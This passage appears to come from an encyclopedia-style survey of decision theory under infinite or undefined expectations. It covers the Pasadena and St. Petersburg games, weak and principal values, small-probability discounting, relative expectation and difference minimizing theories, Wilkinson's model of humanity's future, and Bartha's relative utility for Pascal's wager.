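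### From many plays to one

Someone who repeatedly pays slightly more than the weak expectation will very probably end up behind. Easwaran concluded that the weak expectation should also guide her in a single play. Alexander (2011), in *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, disputes this step, using a modified Pasadena game to argue that the weak expectation can be a very poor measure of what one play is worth and that nobody should rely on it without further information.

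A game's weak expectation can differ from the likely result of a single play. Consider a version of the Pasadena game changed so that the player loses 1 if the first heads comes on any of the first 50 tosses, and wins 3·2^51 if it comes on toss 51. The weak expectation is just under 2, but a single play will almost certainly lose 1.

Ordinary expectations behave in the same way, though. If this game paid nothing after toss 51, it would have finitely many outcomes and an expected utility of about 2, and MEU would recommend paying almost that much for one play. Anyone who accepts MEU for finite gambles therefore can't reject weak expectations merely because a single play usually disappoints. But axioms that do not depend on repetition support MEU in the finite case. Those axioms leave the Pasadena game's value open, so the argument for ln 2 must rest on the long run alone.

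Sprenger and Heesen, in *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations*, think that long-run averages cannot justify valuing the game at ln 2. However many plays the agent commits herself to, there is some small probability that her average will be far from ln 2, and Easwaran's argument requires her to neglect it. But if she may neglect outcomes that improbable, she could just as well neglect only the lowest averages, which would leave a game with limited losses and an infinite expectation. Neglecting only the highest averages would make the same game worth minus infinity. One could insist on neglecting both extremes equally, but Sprenger and Heesen reply that this assumes one way of neglecting outcomes is privileged, which is what the argument was meant to prove. I think this damages Easwaran's argument but not his rule, which remains consistent and still agrees with MEU.

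Their own proposal treats the payoffs as money and assumes that the utility of money is bounded. They prove that even if agents have different utility functions of this kind, the price each would put on the average of n Pasadena games approaches ln 2 dollars as n grows, so they come to agree about long runs. They can still disagree about a single game, but each can value it by its ordinary expected utility, so none of them needs the weak expectation.

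### Principal values and the Agnesi game

Some games similar to the Pasadena game lack even a weak expectation. *Making Do Without Expectations* (Bartha 2016) describes one, the Arroyo game, in which outcome n has probability 1/(n(n + 1)) and the player wins n + 1 if n is odd and loses that amount if n is even. Multiplying payoffs by probabilities gives 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − …, exactly as in the Pasadena game. But the probability of winning or losing more than n + 1 is 1/(n + 1), so the product in the first condition stays at 1 for these values instead of approaching 0.

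The second condition still holds, because the cut-off expectations approach ln 2. One could drop the first condition and value the game at this limit, which is its principal value. Easwaran took up this idea in *Principal Values and Weak Expectations* (2014).

The Agnesi game has a principal value even though its average payoff never settles down over repeated plays. Its payoff follows the Cauchy distribution, with density 1/(π(1 + x²)). The density's symmetric, bell-shaped curve is called the witch of Agnesi, which gave Alexander's *Decision theory meets the Witch of Agnesi* (2012) its title. Gains and losses of the same size are equally likely, so cutting both off at c always leaves an expectation of 0, and the principal value is 0. Without the cut-off, the gains contribute infinity and the losses minus infinity, so the game has no expected utility. It has no weak expectation either, because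 x·Pr(|X| > x) approaches 2/π rather than 0. The lecture notes *More distributions* prove that the average of n plays has the same distribution as a single play, so the average of a billion plays still has a probability of 1/2 of being more than 1 unit away from 0.

A game can also lose its principal value when it improves. Vallentyne and Lauwers describe a Symmetric St. Petersburg game with a 1/4 chance of winning 4, a 1/8 chance of winning 8 and so on, and the same chances of losing the same amounts. Its principal value is 0. Adding one unit to every payoff ought to raise this to 1, but the gains become 5, 9, 17, … and the losses 3, 7, 15, …. A cut-off at 16 keeps the loss of 15 but removes the matching gain of 17, while a cut-off at 20 keeps both. As the cut-off grows, the expectation keeps switching between roughly 0 and roughly 1, so it has no limit. Weak expectations avoid this problem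 because adding one unit to every payoff raises every average by one unit.

The thin-tails condition is worth keeping, but it leaves gaps. Hájek and Smithson's point about small chances of playing St. Petersburg also applies to the Pasadena game. If someone thinks that either pizza or Chinese food might lead to that game, neither dinner has an expected utility for them. Weak expectations solve this problem for Pasadena but not for Arroyo. The puzzle can also arise without chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an infinite population in which person j has a utility of (−1)^(j−1)/j. One can ask for the total utility, but weak expectations don't apply because there is no gamble to repeat.

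Vallentyne and Lauwers fill some gaps by assigning a range of values instead of a single number, and others by comparing gambles by their differences. *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (2026) considers, but does not ultimately endorse, a more drastic remedy: a theory with the right mixture of risk aversion and risk seeking, which might make prospects like Pasadena easier to evaluate.

### Ignoring small probabilities

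In 1714 Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. In 1777 the naturalist Buffon proposed a threshold of 1 in 10,000. He chose this figure because he observed that a healthy man of fifty-six disregards the possibility of dying within the next day, although mortality tables put the odds against it at only 10,189 to 1.

If a player ignores every toss after the k-th, the St. Petersburg game is worth

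(1/2)·2 + (1/4)·4 + … + (1/2^k)·2^k = k.

With Buffon's threshold, k is 13, because 1/2^13 is about 1 in 8,000 and 1/2^14 is about 1 in 16,000. With a threshold of one in a million, k is 19. Rescaling the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one barely changes these figures.

These are believable prices, but the same rule also departs from MEU on gambles that pose no mathematical difficulty. For example, a 1 in 20,000 chance of losing a million units has an expected loss of 50 units, but someone who follows Buffon would pay nothing to remove it.

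Defenders of ignoring small probabilities think MEU goes wrong in finite cases too. Suppose the St. Petersburg game ends after 1,000 tosses and pays nothing if no heads has come up. MEU values this game at 1,000 units, although the player will probably win very little. Pruss (2023) points out that paying a great deal for the shortened game is even more paradoxical than paying the same for the full game, which pays at least as much however the coin lands. Pruss takes this to support the view in *How to avoid maximizing expected utility* (Monton 2019) that one should neglect small probabilities.

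A threshold is hard to justify. Buffon infers what people ought to ignore from what they do ignore, and even a small daily risk accumulates. A 1 in 10,000 chance of death each day amounts to about a two-thirds chance over thirty years. Smith (2014), in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?*, argues instead from the limits of precision. Outcomes with zero probability make no difference to a decision, and no norm can require infinite precision, so for each lottery there must be some positive probability below which an agent need not consider outcomes. At most, this shows that agents may ignore such outcomes, not that they must. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, someone who considers every outcome and pays a fortune to play St. Petersburg does not violate Smith's principle. Yoaav Isaacs adds that this principle, together with another that Smith accepts,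 sometimes leads an agent to take an arbitrarily large risk for an arbitrarily small reward.

### How finely to divide the outcomes

A shuffled pack of cards can be in any of about 8·10^67 orders. The probability of each order is far below any proposed threshold, yet one of them will occur. In the Arroyo game, Buffon's threshold excludes every outcome after the 99th. Each excluded outcome has a probability below 1 in 10,000, but together they have a probability of 1 in 100.

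The verdict therefore depends on what counts as a single outcome. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) gives the example of an even chance of ten more years of happy life. This chance is well above the threshold if the ten years count as one outcome, but if every slightly different way those years could go counts separately, each one falls below the threshold and the rule ignores them all.

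Dominance can fail for the same reason. Suppose a lottery has 20,000 equally likely tickets and the threshold is 1 in 10,000. Act f pays nothing on the first 10,000 tickets and a different amount between 20 and 21 on each of the others. Act g pays nothing on the first 10,000 tickets and 19 on each of the others. Act f dominates g, but each of f's prizes has a probability of only 1 in 20,000, so the rule ignores them all and scores f at 0, while g scores 9.5. Monton would use dominance to break ties, which doesn't help here because the scores are not tied. Smith can choose a lower threshold for this lottery, but then needs a principled way of choosing it.

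Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule with tail discounting, which depends on how extreme a payoff is within its gamble. A payoff is in the right tail if the probability of doing at least that well is below the threshold, and in the left tail if the probability of doing at least that badly is below it. The agent compares gambles by their expected value given that the payoff is in neither tail, and uses the tails only to break ties. Act f now beats g because f's prizes have a total probability of one half.

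Beckstead and Thomas do not recommend this rule. If the threshold is 1 in 100,000, a chance just below it of creating 10^80 lives is no better than a chance just above it of creating one life. And if value has no upper limit, then for any certain good, a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a large enough payoff is still better. Accepting that bet is almost as objectionable as accepting the bets the rule excludes. Cibinel (2023) argues that every precise way of discounting small probabilities, including tail discounting, either produces verdicts of this kind or leads to cyclic preferences, and that letting the threshold vary with context does not help.

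### The devil's offers

Beckstead and Thomas also argue that the problem extends well beyond discounting. In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only a tenth of one per cent, so each looks like an improvement. After 50,000 exchanges, the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than one chance in 10^21 of getting them.

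Any theory must respond in one of three ways.

- Recklessness: for any finite payoff, however good, and any positive probability, however tiny, some larger finite payoff at that probability is better than the first payoff for certain.
- Timidity: at some point, no increase in a payoff, however large, can make up for a slight decrease in its probability.
- Non-transitivity: each exchange is an improvement, but the last ticket is not better than the first.

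If a theory is not timid, the devil can always find a payoff large enough to make the next exchange attractive, and a finite number of exchanges can make the probability as low as he likes. By transitivity, the last ticket is then better than the first. MEU is reckless if utility is unbounded and timid if it is bounded. Weak expectations agree with MEU about all of these tickets, so the same is true of them, and tail discounting is timid.

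Recklessness has consequences even for modest sums. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* compares a charity that will certainly save a thousand lives with research that has a 10^−18 chance of producing 10^27 happy lives. The research will almost certainly achieve nothing, but a theory that ranks options by expected lives puts it first because its expected yield is a billion lives.

Recklessness also conflicts with dominance. For any payoff x₀, there is some x₁ such that a reckless agent considers a 1/2 chance of it better than x₀ for certain, some x₂ such that she considers a 1/4 chance of it better than x₁ for certain, and so on. A game that offers a 1/2^n chance of xₙ for every n is at least as good as the 1/2^n chance of xₙ alone, which is better than xₙ₋₁ for certain. The game is therefore better than each of its possible results, so a player would trade whatever she won for a new ticket.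 A reckless agent must also prefer any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any finite good, because an infinite payoff is better than any finite one.

Timidity avoids these results but makes distant events matter in a strange way. Suppose that n lives exist in another galaxy with probability p, whatever anyone here does. In a separate possibility, which has a much smaller probability q, that galaxy is empty.

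| | Probability p | Probability q | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | n | 0 | 0 |
| Act B | n | n | 0 |
| Act C | n + N | 0 | 0 |

Suppose act B creates n lives with probability q, and act C creates N lives with probability p, where N is a trillion times n and p is more than a trillion times q. Act C then looks vastly better. But if we count all lives, including those that neither act affects, moving from B to C slightly lowers the probability of a payoff, from p + q to p, in return for a larger one. A timid theory implies that in some such case C is not better than B, because of the lives that neither act affects.

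A defender of bounded value could accept this and say that extra lives matter less when there are already many. Beckstead and Thomas also give an argument that does not involve distant places. Suppose one plan has a 0.1 chance of saving 1,000 lives. A second plan seems clearly better if, in the cases where the first would save 1,000, it has a 99 per cent chance of saving 10,000 and otherwise saves 999. After a thousand such changes, each multiplying the larger number by ten and taking one life from the smaller, the result is a 0.099 chance of saving 10^1003 lives, with no one saved otherwise. A timid theory may have to rank this below the original gamble, and if it does, it must reject one of the steps.

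Those who accept recklessness can reply that nobody has reliable intuitions about numbers like 10^50,000, and that people suspect a trick or a mistake when they hear such offers. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, offer a related defence of classical decision theory, a "many muggers" response to Pascal's Mugging. In that case, a stranger promises an astronomical reward in return for one's wallet. If refusing might bring equally vast rewards from other unlikely sources, the stranger's promise gives no special reason to pay. This could make MEU much less reckless in everyday life, where one can rarely rule out such alternatives. It does not help with the devil's tickets, which come with stated probabilities and no rival offers.

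## Comparing options by their differences: relative expectation theory

Altadena pays one unit more than Pasadena however the coin falls, so one can tell that it is better without knowing what either game is worth. Mark Colyvan argued in 2006 that dominance reasoning of this kind largely overcomes the limitation that the Pasadena game exposes in standard decision theory. Two years later, in *Relative Expectation Theory* (2008), he proposed a rule that compares two acts by the average difference between them:

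RE(f, g) = Σ p(s)·(u(f(s)) − u(g(s))).

The agent should prefer f if this relative expectation is positive and g if it is negative. If the positive differences add up to infinity and the negative differences add up to negative infinity, the rule gives no ranking.

The relative expectation of taking the umbrella over leaving it is 0.6·(5 − 0) + 0.4·(5 − 10) = 1, which is also the difference between the expected utilities, 5 and 4. The two methods always match when both expected utilities are finite, because both series then converge absolutely and subtracting them term by term gives the difference between their sums.

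They come apart when the expectations are infinite or undefined.

| First heads on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | … |
| Altadena | 3 | −1 | 11/3 | −3 | … |
| Pasadena | 2 | −2 | 8/3 | −4 | … |
| Difference | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | … |

The relative expectation of Altadena over Pasadena is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. The relative expectation of Petrograd over St. Petersburg is also 1, by the same calculation.

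The rule also covers cases without dominance. Vallentyne and Lauwers change the St. Petersburg game so that it pays 1.8 instead of 2 if the first toss lands heads, and one unit more otherwise. Neither version dominates the other, but the new one has a relative expectation of ½·(−0.2) + ½·1 = 0.4 over the old. Since both games have infinite expected value, this means only that the new game is exactly as good as the old one with 0.4 added to every payoff, so a player should pay up to 0.4 to swap the old game for the new.

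### Three problems

Meacham, in *Difference Minimizing Theory* (2019), raises three problems for Colyvan's rule. One is that the formula needs a single probability for each state, whichever act the agent chooses. Suppose you can make a small or a big bet that a coin your friend Smith is about to toss will land tails. If you make the small bet, you win or lose 1 unit, and Smith, who won't know about it, will toss a fair coin. If you make the big bet, you win or lose 2 units, and Smith will hear of it and help you by tossing a coin with a 2/3 chance of tails. The big bet has an expected utility of 2/3 and the small bet 0, so MEU ranks the big bet higher. Colyvan's rule can't rank them, because there is no single probability of heads. It therefore loses some of MEU's verdicts and, strictly speaking, is not a conservative extension.

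One could redescribe the states, as Savage would, by how each of Smith's two coins would land if he tossed it. Meacham grants that the problem disappears for someone who starts from causal decision theory, which judges acts by what they would bring about. But he wants a rule that people who reject that theory can also use.

A second problem arises when Altadena and Pasadena use different coins. If the Pasadena coin lands heads on the first toss, Pasadena pays 2, and the difference between the games is Altadena's payoff minus 2. That difference has no expectation, and neither does the difference overall. So the rule ranks Altadena above Pasadena only when they share a coin, even though each game's possible payoffs and their probabilities are the same in both cases.

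Meacham reports that Colyvan and Hájek (2016), in *Making Ado Without Expectations*, suggest treating states with equal probabilities as the same state. To compare $5 if a coin lands heads with $6 if a die lands on an even number, one would pair heads with even and tails with odd. Meacham objects that this fails when the probabilities differ even slightly. If the Pasadena coin were biased by one part in a trillion, almost none of the states would match, yet such a small bias should hardly affect which game to choose.

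Finally, the difference between two acts may have no expectation. For example, the difference between playing the Pasadena game and doing nothing is just the Pasadena game. Meacham considers this the mildest of the three problems, since it isn't obvious what someone facing that choice ought to do.

### Adding weak expectations

Vallentyne and Lauwers deal with the last problem by taking the weak expectation of the difference, which is the value that the average difference settles near over many plays. By this measure, the Pasadena game is worth ln 2 more than getting nothing. The same method can rank games of infinite value. Adding each Pasadena payoff to the St. Petersburg payoff for the same toss gives a game that is better than St. Petersburg by ln 2.

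They also allow the difference to have a range of values. Take a game whose payoffs have the same sizes as Pasadena's, with signs that keep the running total of probability times payoff between 0 and 1:

1 − 1/2 − 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 − 1/8 …

Each term keeps the sign of the one before unless that would take the total out of bounds. The total never settles, so the game has no weak expectation, but Vallentyne and Lauwers assign it a range from 0 to 1. The lower end of a game's range is the highest number that its average over many plays is almost sure to reach or exceed, and the upper end is the lowest number that the average is almost sure not to exceed. A game worth 4 to 5 is between 1 and 3 units better than one worth 2 to 3. Ranges of 3 to 10 and 4 to 6 don't rank two games, but taking the difference between the games state by state may still do so.

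This also solves the problem of separate coins for Altadena and Pasadena, because each game's average converges whether or not the games share coins. It doesn't solve the problem for Petrograd and St. Petersburg, because their averages keep growing and the difference between them doesn't converge when the games use separate coins.

### Lining up the outcomes

Meacham stops comparing acts state by state. His method has three steps:

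1. Arrange each act's outcomes from worst to best along a line from 0 to 1, giving each outcome a length equal to its probability under that act.
2. Cut the line wherever either act's utility changes.
3. For each piece, multiply its length by the difference in utility, and add up the results.

Here is the calculation for the bets on Smith's coin.

| Part of the line | 0 to 1/3 | 1/3 to 1/2 | 1/2 to 1 |
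|---|---|---|---|
| Big bet | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| Small bet | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Difference | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| Length × difference | −1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The total is 2/3, as under MEU. The bets' different probabilities of heads no longer matter, because each act is arranged using its own probabilities. Altadena is one unit better than Pasadena even if the two games use separate coins, because Altadena's line is one unit higher at every point.

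Meacham calls this difference minimizing theory because the arrangement minimizes the total area between the two lines. Colyvan's rule fails when there is infinite area on both sides, and this arrangement avoids that whenever possible.

The expected difference between two acts is sometimes undefined, as it is between playing the Pasadena game and getting nothing. Meacham then uses the principal value of the differences, which puts Pasadena ln 2 above nothing. He accepts a finite principal value only if the tails meet a condition of Easwaran's, which ensures that adding one unit to every difference would raise the principal value by one. If the total up to a cut-off never settles as the cut-off rises, but eventually stays above zero, he counts the first act as better. This happens with a version of Pasadena whose running total keeps moving between 1 and 2.

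Meacham admits it is hard to give a principled argument for using principal values, and says anyone who doubts them can keep the rest of the theory. Even the full theory leaves some pairs of options unranked, such as receiving nothing and playing the Symmetric St. Petersburg game, in which a player is as likely to win as to lose each of the amounts 4, 8, 16 and so on. In such cases Meacham permits either choice.

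### Games with the same chances

The two repairs differ on stochastic equivalence, the requirement that options with the same chances of the same utilities be equally good. Suppose someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, on toss n, and then tosses it once more. Double-or-Nothing yields a utility of 2^(n+1) if the extra toss lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Nothing-or-Double reverses these payoffs. Each option gives a 1/2 chance of 0, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on.

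On Meacham's theory, the two games are equally good because their lines coincide. Vallentyne and Lauwers instead compare the games state by state, and the difference in each state is equally likely to be a gain or a loss of 2^(n+1). These differences form the Symmetric St. Petersburg game, whose average does not converge, so they call the two games incomparable. If a million units were added to every payoff of Double-or-Nothing, the games would still be incomparable for Vallentyne and Lauwers, but Double-or-Nothing would be a million units better on Meacham's theory.

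Vallentyne and Lauwers tentatively propose, without defending it, that one option can be better than another by some amount only if the long-run average of the difference supports it. Meacham asks what else, besides the chances and the amounts, could matter to someone who cares only about money. The million units make his question hard to answer.

But stochastic equivalence and stochastic dominance also have a drawback. Double-or-Nothing offers the same chances as St. Petersburg, except that it has a 1/2 chance of 0 instead of 2. St. Petersburg therefore stochastically dominates it, and Meacham's theory ranks St. Petersburg one unit better. Yet Double-or-Nothing is St. Petersburg followed by a fair bet of double or nothing on the winnings. An agent who knew what she had won would be indifferent to that bet, whatever the amount, but before the game she must turn it down and should even accept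 a small loss to avoid it.

Another odd result is that the average of two equally good games can be better than either of them. In every state, the St. Petersburg game pays the average of what Double-or-Nothing and Nothing-or-Double pay, yet it is better than both.

Meacham accepts both results. He thinks they look absurd because we are used to finite cases, in which replacing a payoff with an even chance of double or nothing never changes a gamble's value. Infinitely many replacements can change it, and he has a good argument that everyone should agree. Suppose we start with 1 unit for certain and replace it with an even chance of 2 or 0, then replace the 2 with an even chance of 4 or 0, and so on forever. After k replacements, the gamble gives a 1/2^k chance of 2^k and otherwise 0, so its value is still 1. After infinitely many, it gives 0 for certain.

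Stochastic equivalence is also weaker than another principle that does conflict with dominance. Suppose acts a and a′ have these payoffs, with the pattern continuing in both directions:

| Probability | … | 1/16 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/16 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | … | −32 | −8 | 0 | 8 | 32 | … |
| a′ | … | −48 | −16 | −2 | 0 | 16 | … |

Multiplying payoffs by probabilities gives …, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, … for a and the same numbers shifted by one place, …, −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, …, for a′. A principle that treated acts as equal whenever their weighted payoffs could be matched one to one would make a and a′ equal, even though a has the higher payoff in every state. Requiring stochastic equivalence avoids this result, because the two acts don't offer the same chances of the same payoffs. Meacham's theory ranks a above a′.

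### An argument against stochastic equivalence

Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane gave a more serious argument in *Preference for equivalent random variables* (2009). They proved that stochastic equivalence contradicts some other plausible principles when utility is unbounded. Meacham sets out a simplified version, which uses three games. S is St. Petersburg. D doubles its payoff if the extra toss lands heads, and pays 2 if it lands tails. T is D with heads and tails swapped. All three offer the same chances of the same payoffs. If the first heads comes on toss n, the payoffs and their differences are:

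| | Extra toss heads | Extra toss tails |
|---|---|---|
| S | 2^n | 2^n |
| D | 2^(n+1) | 2 |
| T | 2 | 2^(n+1) |
| D − S | 2^n | 2 − 2^n |
| S − T | 2^n − 2 | −2^n |
| (D − S) − (S − T) | 2 | 2 |

The argument counts an agent as indifferent between two options if she prefers neither, and it has three premises besides stochastic equivalence:

- Negative transitivity: if she is indifferent between a and b, and between b and c, she is indifferent between a and c. (Her preferences must also be transitive in the usual sense.)
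- Coherent indifference: if she is indifferent between a and b, she is indifferent between the difference a − b and nothing.
- Coherent strict preference: if a pays more than b in every state, by at least some fixed amount, she prefers a.

By stochastic equivalence, she is indifferent between D and S, and between S and T. By coherent indifference, she is then indifferent between D − S and nothing, and between S − T and nothing. Negative transitivity makes her indifferent between D − S and S − T. By coherent indifference again, she is indifferent between (D − S) − (S − T) and nothing. But that difference is 2 units for certain, which she must prefer to nothing.

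Meacham rejects negative transitivity. He points out that an agent can lack a preference between two options without thinking that they have the same value. D − S combines unlimited gains with unlimited losses, and it is unclear how to compare it with getting nothing. If the two were equal, adding a unit to one would make the agent prefer that one, but here it wouldn't.

He supports this with a fourth game, the earlier Double-or-Nothing game (N). N − S pays 2^n on heads and −2^n on tails. As with D − S, and for the same reason, the agent has no preference between N − S and nothing. Yet she should prefer D − S to N − S, because D − S pays the same on heads and 2 units more on tails. So she can lack a preference between D − S and nothing, and between nothing and N − S, without lacking one between D − S and N − S.

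This is a convincing case against negative transitivity, and anyone who accepts that some options are incomparable already has reason to doubt that principle. But Meacham's theory also violates coherent indifference, if being indifferent means assigning the same value. It assigns D and S exactly the same value but can't rank D − S against getting nothing. That is awkward for a theory that developed out of comparing options by their differences. Vallentyne and Lauwers give up stochastic equivalence to keep the link between how much better one option is than another and what the difference between them is worth.

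Colyvan and Hájek are more cautious than either side. They conclude that relative expectation theory and a rival, Paul Bartha's relative utility theory, both make progress on the problems but neither solves them all. Meacham reports that results like these also made Colyvan and Hájek wary of stochastic equivalence, though they don't reject it.

In *How to co-exist with nonexistent expectations*, McCutcheon (2021) amends their version of relative expectation theory and calls the result a "conservative extension of expected utility theory". In an earlier version, McCutcheon (2018) argued that assigning a value to a gamble with no expectation exposes an agent to a diachronic Dutch book, a series of bets offered at different times that she would accept one by one but that together guarantee a loss. This is a reason to compare such gambles without assigning them values. Under the 2018 theory,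 an agent never prefers one of two games with the same chances of the same payoffs, which is a weaker claim than that the games are equal. McCutcheon also found that comparing differences doesn't protect an agent from a Dutch book if she assigns infinite expectation to a gamble she actually faces.

McCutcheon's other argument is about what an agent should believe when someone offers her such a gamble. Suppose the agent gives some probability to there being a limit on the expected utility of any possible gamble, and assumes a limit on how much utility can accrue in a fixed time. McCutcheon argues that Brandon Carter's anthropic principles, which concern what observers can infer from their own existence, then put upper and lower bounds on the gamble's expected value. This holds even if the agent thinks the person making the offer may be honest. The argument might resolve the puzzle for real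 offers, but it can't be used to rank Altadena and Pasadena when their payoffs are stipulated.

### The value of humanity's future

Hayden Wilkinson argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that gambles without an expected value are a practical problem, because humanity's future may be such a gamble. The argument assumes that a life matters equally whenever and wherever it occurs, that an outcome is better if the lives in it have greater total value, and that risky options should be ranked by expected total value.

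Wilkinson considers a time, perhaps a thousand or a billion years away, after which we can predict nothing specific. If life survives until then, it may exist in many separate clusters. The universe's accelerating expansion would eventually carry these so far apart that no disaster in one could reach another. In each period, a cluster has some chance of dying out and at least as great a chance of founding a new one. The value of the future is proportional to the clusters' combined lifespans, and is equally likely to be positive or negative, since the average life might be good or bad.

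If a cluster is exactly as likely to found another as to die out, life will certainly end at some point. But the expected number of clusters never falls, so the expected total of cluster-years is infinite. Wilkinson replaces the model's complicated distribution with a simpler one that behaves in the same way, the Aquila game, in which the probability density of a total value v is

p(v) = a/(b + |v|·√|v|),

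where a and b are positive constants. For large totals, making the threshold four times larger only halves the chance of exceeding it. The good futures therefore contribute infinity to the expectation, and the bad ones minus infinity.

Even someone who doubts this model faces the problem, because any positive probability of the Aquila game leaves the whole prospect without an expectation, as a small chance of playing Pasadena does. Wilkinson uses this to answer several objections. We don't know that endless growth is physically impossible, and the Aquila game gives no probability to an infinite future anyway. We also can't rule out that no disaster could strike every cluster at once. If good futures are more likely than bad ones, one can use a skewed version of the game, with a larger constant a₁ for positive totals and a smaller a₂ for negative ones. The argument seems strong against anyone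 who accepts its moral assumptions and won't give the model a probability of exactly zero.

Wilkinson then tests theories on five choices:

1. No change: two breakfast cereals, with the same prospects for the future.
2. Improving the present: saving a life now, which adds a fixed amount to every outcome.
3. Improving the future: a political campaign that makes good futures more likely relative to bad ones.
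4. Reducing extinction risk: raising the probability that the game takes place at all, where extinction counts as 0.
5. Several of these changes at once.

Neither expected value theory nor weak expectations can rank the options in any of them, including the two cereals. The average of many Aquila games becomes more spread out as the number of games grows.

Relative expectation theory does better, at least in the version that lines up outcomes from worst to best. It ranks the cereals equally, and ranks saving the life and running the campaign above doing nothing. But it can't compare reducing the risk of extinction with doing nothing, because raising the probability of survival makes both the best and the worst futures more likely, so the differences add up to infinity at one end of the line and minus infinity at the other. The combined theory of Vallentyne and Lauwers would also fail, because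 in the states where the intervention saves humanity, the difference between acting and not acting is an Aquila game.

The theory that Wilkinson favours, Invariant Value Theory, cuts off a small probability ε at each end of the line, averages what remains, and then lets ε shrink to zero. If v(P) is the value a fraction P of the way along an option's line, the option is worth

IV = lim ∫ v(P) dP, from P = ε to P = 1 − ε, as ε → 0.

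This equals the expected value if there is one. The Aquila game gets 0, because the two halves of its line cancel at every ε. Principal values also cut off both tails, but at a given payoff size rather than a given probability.

To compare skewed games, Wilkinson applies the same cut to the difference between two options' lines, v_f(P) − v_g(P). This handles all five cases. Reducing the risk of extinction is an improvement if good futures are more likely than bad ones, and makes no difference if they are equally likely. Meacham's theory also handles extinction, since it also trims the differences at both ends.

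One of the two objections Wilkinson discusses is that cutting equal probabilities from both ends is arbitrary, since one could cut twice as much from the top as from the bottom. Wilkinson answers that only equal cuts give every symmetric gamble the value at its centre. This answer will persuade people who already think equal and opposite tails cancel, but Sprenger and Heesen objected to much the same assumption in the argument for weak expectations.

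The other objection is that the theory violates independence. A tail's weight is its constant, a₁ for the good tail and a₂ for the bad one. Doubling the weight quadruples the payoff at each point far along the tail, so for small ε a tail counts in proportion to the square of its weight. Suppose that, with weights measured in some small unit, prospect f has a good tail of 3 and a bad tail of 2, g has a good tail of 2 and no bad tail, and h has no good tail and a bad tail of 4.

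| | Good tail | Bad tail | Good² − bad² |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| g | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Even chance of f or h | 1.5 | 3 | −6.75 |
| Even chance of g or h | 1 | 2 | −3 |

The theory ranks f above g, but mixing each of them equally with h reverses the ranking. Wilkinson replies that no theory of this kind can satisfy independence without violating some other very plausible condition. That may be so, but the standard derivation of MEU also relies on independence. Someone who adopts this theory to preserve expected value can therefore no longer use that derivation to justify expected value in all cases.

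The theory implies that if good futures are even slightly more likely than bad ones, any increase in humanity's chance of survival is better than any finite benefit to people alive now. Wilkinson finds this counterintuitive, but suspects that every faithful extension of expected value theory will share it. The result also depends entirely on which tail is heavier, so if bad futures are slightly more likely, the theory ranks any reduction in the chance of survival above any finite present benefit.

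## Infinite values: relative utility and hyperreal expectations

Every prize so far has been finite, but Pascal's wager includes one that is infinitely good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager* describes the wager as an argument for at least taking steps to believe in God. If God exists, those who wager for God gain eternal life, which has infinite utility. Everything else at stake is finite. If wagering for God leads to salvation with probability p, its expected utility is p·∞ plus a finite amount, which is ∞ for any p above zero.

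But this calculation also gives nearly every other course of action infinite expected value. Someone who tosses a coin and wagers for God only on heads has a p/2 chance of the infinite reward, and (p/2)·∞ is also ∞. Waiting to see whether one's lottery ticket wins, and wagering only if it does, has infinite expected value too. Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, considers this one of the two most compelling recent objections to the wager.

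Chen and Rubio (2020) give simpler examples in *Surreal Decisions*. Three coin tosses each yield a utility of ∞ on heads, and on tails they yield 10,000, 0 and −10,000 respectively. All three have an expected utility of ∞, although the first is plainly the best and the last the worst. If the agent also risks an infinite punishment, the expected utility contains ∞ − ∞ and is undefined, even when the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of the reward.

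An infinite good also violates continuity, which requires that some lottery between salvation and getting nothing be exactly as good as $1. If salvation is infinitely good, any positive chance of it is better than $1, and a zero chance is worse.

### Relative utility

Bartha drops continuity and keeps the other standard axioms. Instead of giving each option a utility of its own, he compares A with B from a base point Z that is worse than both:

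U(A, B; Z) = (u(A) − u(Z)) / (u(B) − u(Z)).

In the umbrella example, with getting wet as the base point, taking the umbrella has a relative utility of 5/4 compared with leaving it at home. The relative utility of A compared with B is above 1 exactly when A has the higher expected utility, so the theory agrees with MEU about finite gambles. If A is infinitely good and B and the base point Z are not, the relative utility is ∞. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, relative utilities average as ordinary utilities do, so a gamble that yields A with probability p and A′ otherwise has a relative utility of p·U(A, B; Z) + (1 − p)·U(A′, B; Z).

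Now let B be salvation and Z be nothing. Salvation has a relative utility of 1 and nothing has 0, so a chance p of salvation has a relative utility of p. Wagering for God is therefore twice as good as letting a fair coin decide whether to wager for God. The choice of B matters, because if B were $1, every positive chance of salvation would have a relative utility of ∞.

The choice of the base point Z also matters. Compared with salvation, a finite good scores 0, because any chance of salvation is better. Chen and Rubio's three coin tosses therefore all score 1/2, as if they were equally good. But by independence, an even chance of playing the best or the worst toss is exactly as good as playing the middle one, since the 10,000 and the −10,000 cancel. So with the worst toss as Z, the middle toss scores 1/2 against the best, which ranks the three tosses correctly.

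### Hyperreal sums

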